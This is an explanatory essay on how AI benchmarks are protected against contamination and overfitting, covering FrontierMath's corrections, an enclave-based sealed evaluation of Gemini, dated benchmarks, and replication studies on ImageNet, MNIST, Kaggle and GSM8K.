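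The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That isn't evidence of leakage, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had presented, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also cites different versions of the problem set, one with 180 problems and the other with 290.

OpenAI still supports the project. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the benchmark with a corrected version of 338 problems, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that twelve of them are public.

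### The sealed test of August 2026

To test a commercial model, either the evaluator gives the company the questions or the company gives the evaluator the model. Companies almost never hand over the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. It describes a third option, which Google DeepMind tried in the summer of 2026 with two evaluators, AVERI (a non-profit that audits AI companies) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The model answered the questions inside a sealed computing environment that neither side could look into.

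The environment is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. It also lets outsiders verify what software is running. It computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. The chip's manufacturer vouches for this signing key. An evaluator can compare the signed hash with the hash of software it has inspected, and send its questions only if the two match.

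This protects one user against a dishonest cloud company. A test involves two users who also distrust each other, and each has secret code as well as secret data. Google doesn't want to show how it runs its model, and an evaluator may not want to show how it grades. In Trask and colleagues' proposed design, both sides black out the secret parts of their code. A program then checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator knows that the code it can't read can't leak its questions.

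A test then goes as follows:

1. One side rents the computer and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other privilege.
2. Both sides request the signed hash and check it.
3. Each side uploads its code and its secret material, the model or the questions, over an encrypted connection.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out passages, and approves it.
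5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on beforehand.

OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, had rehearsed this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the trial used only public material. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset.

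In 2026 both sides did, in tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap commercial model from the year before. The model ran on a single graphics processor in Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and were meant to get the model to help with such things as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

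Neither test produced a public score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, with mostly qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. The pilot shows that such a test can be run, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe the model is.

Trask and colleagues don't say what the pilot cost. They put the extra computing at under 5%, or less than half an hour on a ten-hour test, but they took that figure from an earlier NVIDIA article rather than measuring it. The larger burden was the time lawyers spent drawing up agreements and engineers spent reviewing code. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for its work.

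### How well the prompts were hidden

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the announcement by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper supports a more cautious claim. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions, because Gemini depends on Google's own software and rewriting the model to use only public components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to check that they got the same hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

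The pilot also ran on Google's cloud, although Google was the party that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. An enclave protects its contents as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together to break it. But a cloud company has physical access to its machines, and in October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that uses such access to extract secret keys from enclaves of the type used here. Nothing suggests that Google did this, and the effort would have been out of proportion to the value of a few safety prompts. Still, an evaluator with more valuable questions would do better to use a third company's cloud.

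Even with these gaps, the arrangement protected the prompts far better than the usual one, in which Google would have received them. Google would have had to cheat deliberately to read them from the enclave, whereas a badly configured log is enough to expose prompts sent over an ordinary interface.

The term "double-blind" is also questionable. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, so their expectations can't affect the result. In the pilot, Google knew that AVERI was testing its model, and AVERI's staff knew whose answers they were grading, so a grader with a low opinion of Google could have been harsher. The two sides had mutual secrecy, which protects the questions and the weights but doesn't prevent biased grading.

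The enclave alone also doesn't guarantee that the model inside is the one the public uses. Meta's entry on Arena was a version tuned to please voters, and a company could just as easily load one tuned to be cautious into an enclave. An evaluator could guard against this by sending some less valuable questions to both the sealed model and the public one and comparing the answers.

### Answers that don't exist yet

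All these arrangements hide answers that already exist. Contests such as CAFA 5 don't need to, because the answers don't exist until after the systems are finished.

CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run this way every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's shape, or have done so but not yet published it, give the organisers its amino acid sequence, and the organisers pass it on to the teams. Automatic systems usually have three days to return a prediction, and teams working by hand have about three weeks. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory's result.

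Their main measure is the global distance test. After laying the predicted shape over the real one as closely as possible, they calculate

(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4. Memorised test answers couldn't explain the result, because the answers weren't in any database when DeepMind trained the system.

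CASP doesn't need any of NIST's rules about inspecting the test inputs, because studying the sequences is part of the task, and teams may do so until the deadline. The assessors also judge the predictions without knowing which team made them, so "double-blind" describes CASP better than it describes the Gemini pilot. Once a round is over, everyone can see the questions, the answers and the predictions.

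Few fields have laboratories that steadily produce new answers. Even for proteins, a round has only around a hundred targets, and as in CAFA 5, they aren't a random sample. Some closely resemble proteins whose shapes are already known, which makes their shapes much easier to predict. The assessors therefore report results separately for proteins with no known relative.

Unsolved problems in mathematics are another source of test data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* has 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so there is no answer key to keep secret. But an open problem is a reliable test only until someone publishes a solution. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 at once. Epoch keeps a list of such solutions because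 later models may train on them and simply repeat a published proof.

### Benchmarks with dates

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to keep collecting new questions and record when each one appeared. LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, collects programming problems from contest websites such as LeetCode and AtCoder and records the date of each contest. A researcher testing a model whose training data end in March uses only problems from April onwards. LiveBench, from the same year, draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Its creators planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, so that the whole test would be replaced in half a year, and to delay publishing the newest questions.

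The dates also help reveal contamination. A model that has memorised old problems should do well on those published before its training ended and suddenly worse on later ones. LiveCodeBench found that a DeepSeek model's scores fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after about the time of the model's release. Its scores on problems from the other sites stayed fairly steady, which suggests that LeetCode material in particular had got into its training data.

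A drop may also mean that the newer problems are harder. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can compare the model with one whose training ended before either group of problems appeared. Suppose there are 200 problems from before the first model's cutoff and 200 from after it. The first model falls from 60% to 45%, and the comparison model falls from 50% to 46%. The newer problems seem to be about four points harder, so contamination would account for the other 11 points of the first model's drop. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error is about ten points, so even an 11-point difference only just counts as evidence.

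Dated questions also have weaknesses. A new contest problem may closely resemble an old one, and its date would not reveal this. The researcher also has to trust the company's stated cutoff date for its training data, and many companies keep training their models on newer material after that date. Above all, someone has to keep collecting new problems. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench had 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025, so all of them could appear in training data collected in 2026.

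### Comparing one year with the next

If a model scored 70% on last year's questions and a new one scores 65% on this year's, nobody can say which is better. The surest way to compare them is to run the old model on the new questions too. If it scores 60%, the new model is ahead by five points. But each rerun costs money, and companies withdraw old models, after which nobody outside the company can run them.

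Organisers can instead repeat some questions from one version to the next and use them to link the two scales, as examination boards do. The repeated questions must stay uncontaminated, but they have been in use longest, so they have had the most time to leak. Small errors also build up along the chain. If each monthly link adds an independent error of one point, a comparison across twelve links has an error of √12, or about 3.5 points. A benchmark that changes every month therefore works well for ranking current models but much less well for measuring progress over several years.

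Corrections cause the same problem. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, scores on the 2026 version of FrontierMath are not necessarily comparable with earlier ones, because Epoch changed both the problems and the way it checks answers. Epoch reran some older models on the new version to make their scores comparable again.

### Errors that outsiders can't find

Those corrections were extensive. In May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, when Epoch released the new version, its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. According to the wiki, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Expert mathematicians had written and checked these problems, and AI companies had been quoting scores on them for a year and a half.

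An error in a single hidden problem can matter. In January 2026 Epoch found that its grading program had wrongly rejected correct answers from five OpenAI entries on one of the hardest problems. There are about 50 problems at that level, so each is worth about two percentage points. Someone who could read both the problem and the model's answer might have noticed the error earlier, but only Epoch and OpenAI had access to both.

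According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, correcting the errors raised scores across the board and left the order of the models broadly the same. This makes sense, because a problem with a wrong answer key is usually impossible for every model to get right. Such a problem understates what the models can do, but it rarely favours one of them.

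Publishing the questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the errors quickly, either. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were public, and companies reported scores on both for months before OpenAI's audits found that many of the tasks were broken. But OpenAI could audit the tasks because it could read them, and anyone who doubted its findings could read them too. With FrontierMath, readers have to trust Epoch about what was wrong and whether the corrections are right.

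Organisers can allow some scrutiny while keeping the test hidden. MLCommons publishes practice prompts so that outsiders can see the kind of prompts AILuminate uses, and keeps a separate hidden set to prevent overfitting. Epoch's twelve public problems also allow some scrutiny, but twelve is too few to estimate an error rate reliably. If 42% of all problems were faulty, a random sample of twelve would contain about five faulty ones, but could easily contain two or eight.

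An organiser can also publish which models got which questions right, without releasing the questions themselves. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, its answer key may be wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* describes a similar method, in which researchers use the pattern of answers to pick out suspicious questions for experts to check. The method can't detect an error that makes every model fail, because the results look the same as for a very hard question.

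*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) criticises secretive dataset curation, among other faults in current testing, and favours delayed openness, in which organisers keep questions secret during use and publish them afterwards. Organisers can also publish a hash of the secret file on the first day, so that readers can later confirm that nobody has altered the questions. Anyone can inspect the questions once they are published, but by then companies and their customers have already acted on the scores.

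## How much overfitting fresh test data have found

Hiding test data costs money and makes errors harder to find, so it matters how much score inflation it prevents. Researchers can measure this inflation directly on a benchmark that has been public for years. They build a second test set using the original procedure, run the old systems on it unchanged, and compare the two sets of scores.

### Telling overfitting from harder questions

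If scores fall on fresh test data, the cause may be overfitting to the old test set or harder new items. Testing many systems helps to separate the two causes, because later systems had far more opportunity to adapt to the old test set than the first ones did. A system developed ten years after the first, for example, builds on hundreds of earlier scores.

Suppose researchers retest five spam filters, numbered in the order in which developers built them:

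| Filter | Old test set | New test set, if its messages are harder | New test set, if half of each gain was overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 81% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% | 82% |
| 4 | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| 5 | 88% | 83% | 84% |

Harder messages lower every filter's score by about the same amount. Overfitting lowers the later filters' scores more, so on a graph of new scores against old ones the line has a slope of one half instead of one. The order of the filters is the same either way, so an unchanged ranking doesn't rule out overfitting. The slope is more informative, but if all five filters had overfitted by five points, the scores would look exactly as they do with harder messages.

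### New photographs for two old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals. Two members of the team labelled them, whereas paid students had labelled the originals. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr, which the original team had also searched, and they dated from about the same years as the originals. Workers hired online checked them under nearly the same instructions as before.

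Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These are some of the results, all but one of them for convolutional networks, the usual neural networks for images at the time:

| Benchmark and model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 points |
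| CIFAR-10, a leading method before convolutional networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point. The best ImageNet model's top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among its five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the best models five years earlier.

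The models' ranking hardly changed, however, and newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. The best-fit lines have slopes of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, so a gain of one point on the old test set went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. If overfitting had built up over the years, the slopes would have been below one.

The slope of 1.69 looks more impressive than it is, because a model that scores 98% has little room to gain on the old test set and much more on the new one. Recht's team also fitted the scores on a scale that allows for this, the probit scale. It replaces each accuracy with the point on the standard normal curve that has that share of the curve to its left, so 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. They offer a simple model to justify it. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s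 − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Making every image harder by the same amount then moves every classifier the same distance down the probit scale. The published CIFAR-10 accuracies fit this very well. The seven models in the paper's main table drop by 0.42 to 0.48 on that scale, with no sign that the newer ones lost more. On ImageNet the drop grows slightly, from about 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best model. If the best model had dropped only as much as AlexNet, it would have scored 73.7% instead of 72.2%. That 1.5-point difference could come from mild overfitting, chance, or a wider spread of difficulty in the new images.

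Recht's team has direct evidence that small differences in how images are chosen greatly affect scores. The hired workers saw grids of 48 photographs and clicked on those that showed, say, a bow tie. The share of workers who picked a photograph is its selection frequency. From one pool of candidates, the team built three test sets, all with correct labels. On the set with an average selection frequency of 0.93, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original images. They scored 3 points lower on the set with an average of 0.85, and 12 points lower on the set with 0.73, which the main results use. Nobody had tuned a model on any of these images, so overfitting can't explain the 14-point range.

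The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by that measure the main new set was no harder than the old one, yet the models scored 12 points lower on it. Part of the drop probably comes from the same kind of luck that inflates a winner's development score. With only ten or so workers per photograph, some doubtful pictures get a high frequency by chance, and a team that picks pictures by their frequency will collect some of these. The new images would then be less clear than their measured frequencies indicate.

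Harder images are still the best explanation for most of the drop, but Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that overfitting lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount. Testing for that, they say, would require new images from exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

### The lost MNIST digits

Such images existed for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since 1994. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but published only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, worked out how the creators had cropped, resized and centred the digits, and rebuilt the whole test set from the original US government scans. They tuned the reconstruction to match only the training images. An early neural network made almost exactly as many errors on their version of the 10,000 published digits as on the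 originals, so the reconstruction has little effect on scores.

All ten models reported in detail did worse on the lost digits. The early network's error rate rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and the best model's from 0.24% to 0.32%. The largest increase was 0.41 percentage points. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, and the best model on the old digits was also the best on the lost ones.

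All ten models were tested on the same two sets of digits, so all ten increases could occur without overfitting if the published set of 10,000 was slightly easier than the new one. The published set wasn't a purely random sample, since almost half of it is a consecutive block written by only 48 people. The increases are therefore an upper limit on how much 25 years of reuse had affected the scores. Even so, an increase of 0.1 points matters on a benchmark where good models differ by about that much.

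Yadav and Bottou explain why classifiers can keep their ranking even when their scores change. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. On 40 digits only the first is wrong, and on 10 only the second is wrong. The digits that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison, and a split of 40 to 10 is very unlikely to be luck. The result would still be significant at 95% confidence if it were one of more than 4,500 comparisons that a researcher had listed in advance. The estimate of each classifier's error rate becomes uncertain much sooner. After 50 experiments, the margin of error for the first classifier's 2% error rate is already half a percentage point, which is wider than the 0.3-point gap between the two classifiers.

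### 120 Kaggle competitions

Digits and photographs are only two kinds of data, and making a new test set for each benchmark is slow. Roelofs and colleagues looked for overfitting more quickly by comparing scores on the public and private parts of Kaggle competitions' test sets. Most competitions divide the test data randomly, so the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance. If the public score is well above the private one, overfitting is the likely cause.

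The team examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by accuracy. For each one, they subtracted private accuracy from public accuracy and averaged the difference over all submissions. Most of the averages were within two percentage points of zero, and about as many were negative as positive, as would happen by chance.

Five competitions had clearly higher public than private scores, but none is a good example of overfitting. In a contest on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not comparable. Another used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had small test sets, with 90 public items in one and 100 and 209 private items in the others. In these competitions the gap also shrank among the very best submissions,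 where overfitting should have been greatest.

An average over all submissions could hide overfitting by the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of submissions in each competition. The leaders' public and private scores typically differed by less than one point. One contest, run by the insurer Allstate, drew 24,532 submissions, and its leaders' public scores were about one point too high. In a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, the leaders did slightly better on the private part.

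The most sensitive test did find some evidence of overfitting. It calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance, most of all among the top submissions and least among each team's first submissions. This pattern would fit people slowly adapting to the public part. However, the calculation treats submissions as if each had its own random division, and on a test set of 200,000 items even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The natural reading is mild overfitting, too small to have changed who did well.

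Roelofs and colleagues found similar results in the competitions scored by measures other than accuracy, though they had no margins of error for these. Based on the 34 accuracy competitions, they suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum size for a test set that many people will use.

They also question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable at all. Their evidence doesn't support that much doubt, because Kaggle's entrants worked under such limits. A team that can submit only a few times a day, and knows that hidden data will decide the winner, has good reason not to chase the public score. The study shows that little overfitting occurs with these protections in place, but it can't show what would happen without them.

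### Why there was so little

In the worst case, a few hundred submissions can inflate a score by ten points, but the effects measured with fresh test data are small. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some better supported by the data than others.

The best documented is that models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compares 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counts how often both are right or both are wrong about an image. If their errors were independent, two models with error rates a and b would agree on a share

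ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the images, which averages 62% over all the pairs. They actually agreed on 85%. More than a quarter of the images were so easy that all 66 models got them right, and 4.7% defeated every one. Luck can affect only the images in between. If a researcher tried 1,000 equally good models with this level of agreement and kept the best, its score on ImageNet's 50,000 images would be only about 0.4 points too high.

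This does not explain the whole puzzle. The paper proves that the measured similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models with the same guarantee. But the ordinary union bound already allows 257,397 models on ImageNet with every score within a point of its true value, provided that nobody chose the models after seeing earlier scores. When choices do depend on earlier scores, the number of possible models is astronomically larger, and a factor of four hardly matters. A much stronger result in the paper allows about 100 million models, but it assumes that the models' errors are independent outside a set of easy images. They are not, and the paper argues that this probably makes the true number even higher.

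The number of possible answers is a weaker explanation for the lack of overfitting than it first appears. Feldman and colleagues proved that having many classes gives some protection, but it applies in full only while the number of submissions is small compared with the number of test images per class. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, and researchers have made far more submissions than that. The replications also count against this explanation. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and has probably had more tuning than ImageNet, because experiments on it take little compute, yet its newer models lost no more accuracy on fresh test data than its older ones. Forty of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure normally applied to tasks with two classes, and Roelofs's team saw no general overfitting in those either.

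Another possible explanation is that researchers build only on clear improvements, which would make the whole field a slow version of the Ladder. Nobody has measured how large a gain has to be before others adopt a method. On 50,000 images, with models that agree as often as these do, a gain of half a point is about three standard errors, so even a fairly small improvement is usually real. The many papers that report gains of less than a point are therefore weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem. The explanation is much less convincing for a test set of 1,000 items.

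Recht and colleagues found little in their results to favour one explanation over another, and several may be true at once. Real progress was also possible on all these tasks, and people who can win by improving their models don't need to exploit noise. Roelofs's team observed that in Kaggle's competitions, improving a model was easier than overfitting to the test set.

### A fresh copy of a school arithmetic test

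Language models may have trained on the test questions themselves, so these reassuring results don't automatically apply to them.

The closest equivalent of the ImageNet experiment concerns GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 2,108 problems for a new version, GSM1k, without help from any language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. After a further quality check, they removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

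They took more trouble than most to check that the new test was no harder:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one, and paid them for spotting the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models whose training data were older than GSM8K did about equally well on both.

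Some models lost up to 8 points on the new problems. The losses were concentrated in certain model families. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Harder problems would have lowered the leading models' scores too. On ImageNet, by contrast, every model fell by a similar amount. With tests of about this size, a 3-point difference for one model could be chance, but the same loss across many models in a family is very unlikely to be chance.

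Memorised questions are part of the cause. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy, but only weakly (rank correlation 0.36). One of the most inflated models gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have passed on the right reasoning without the questions. Another group of models had seen a few GSM8K problems in training and showed hardly any inflation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers also collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score, which is ordinary overfitting to a test set.

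The paper gives two possible reasons why the leading models did so well. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need the leaked answers. The paper favours the second because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that didn't score lower on the new problems, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. A strong model also has less to gain from a leak, since one that can solve 95% of new problems can add at most 5 points by memorising the rest. Even the models with inflated scores had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them.

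These results describe models from the first half of 2024, and by June the best ones scored above 95% on GSM8K. Developers have since moved to harder tests, where leaked answers can matter more. Leading models have reproduced fixes from SWE-bench Verified, so their clean record on school arithmetic doesn't extend to every benchmark.

### Practising for the exam

A fresh copy of a test can't reveal every way a score misleads. A developer can train a model on thousands of questions of the same type as the test's without using any from the test itself. The model will do just as well on a new copy, and its score will be accurate, but its lead over other models may reflect this training more than broader ability.

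Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much difference this makes. They took 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been turned into assistants, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to the main training data. To compare the two groups at equal computing cost, they fitted the equation

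A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, c is the computing power below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at the same computing power.

The newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K. Every model then received the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained a great deal from the extra training and the newer ones very little, presumably because the newer models had already had something like it.

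Two further experiments support this interpretation. When the team gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models pulled ahead by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. The team also changed the form of the questions. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no significant lead under that method. When the same questions appeared as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the probability method removed their lead. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in either form, so most of the advantage seems to have been skill at multiple choice.

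Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. The researchers recommend giving all models the same preparation before comparing them.

The right comparison depends on how the reader will use the model. Someone who plans to train a base model further needs the score after equal preparation. Someone who will use a model without further training needs its original score, because a model that has been trained on the task really is better at it. The experiment shows that the older models could have gained the same skill with little extra training, which doesn't mean that the newer ones lack it.

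*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (March 2026) applies the same idea to reasoning models. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with additional training scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. The gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning had made both the original and these versions familiar with the task. The pattern was similar at two model sizes and on four reasoning benchmarks. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a stronger model and kept its lead. Some gains from extra training therefore go beyond familiarity with the task, but an ordinary benchmark score doesn't separate them from gains that come from familiarity.

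### Whether private tests last longer

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found no sign that private ones stay useful for longer than public ones. Private benchmarks should last longer if leaked questions are the main reason that benchmarks stop being useful. The researchers conclude that keeping test data private won't by itself prevent saturation, which happens when the best models score so close together, near the highest level anyone has reached, that the benchmark can no longer separate them.

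To measure this, they take the gap between the best model and the fifth best and divide it by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is

exp(−R²)

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance. They call a benchmark highly saturated if the index is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 met that standard.

That count depends heavily on the team's decision to replace the number of questions with its square root, which they did to stop benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 91% on 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 89%. The formula treats the test as having 100 questions, so the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points and the index is 0.80, which counts as highly saturated. With the real number of questions, the standard error is 0.42 points and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar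 and colleagues used the real numbers, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same one of five saturation bands. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The comparison of private and public tests is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time. On a simple count, then, the study could not have found a statistically significant advantage for private tests. Four cases are too few to support the paper's claim that the data rule out faster saturation of public benchmarks.

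The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age did have one of the most consistent effects in a model that considered all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, but the formula includes the number of questions, which accounts for some of that result. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age, which is plausible because harder questions take longer to solve.

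Saturation is also a different problem from overfitting. If five models have all mastered school arithmetic, they will score close to 100% on any fair test of it, even if the questions are hidden. A private test can protect the accuracy of scores even if it saturates as quickly as a public one. Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-2, which have public and private questions of about equal difficulty, would allow a fairer comparison between the two, because both sets have the same subject and age.
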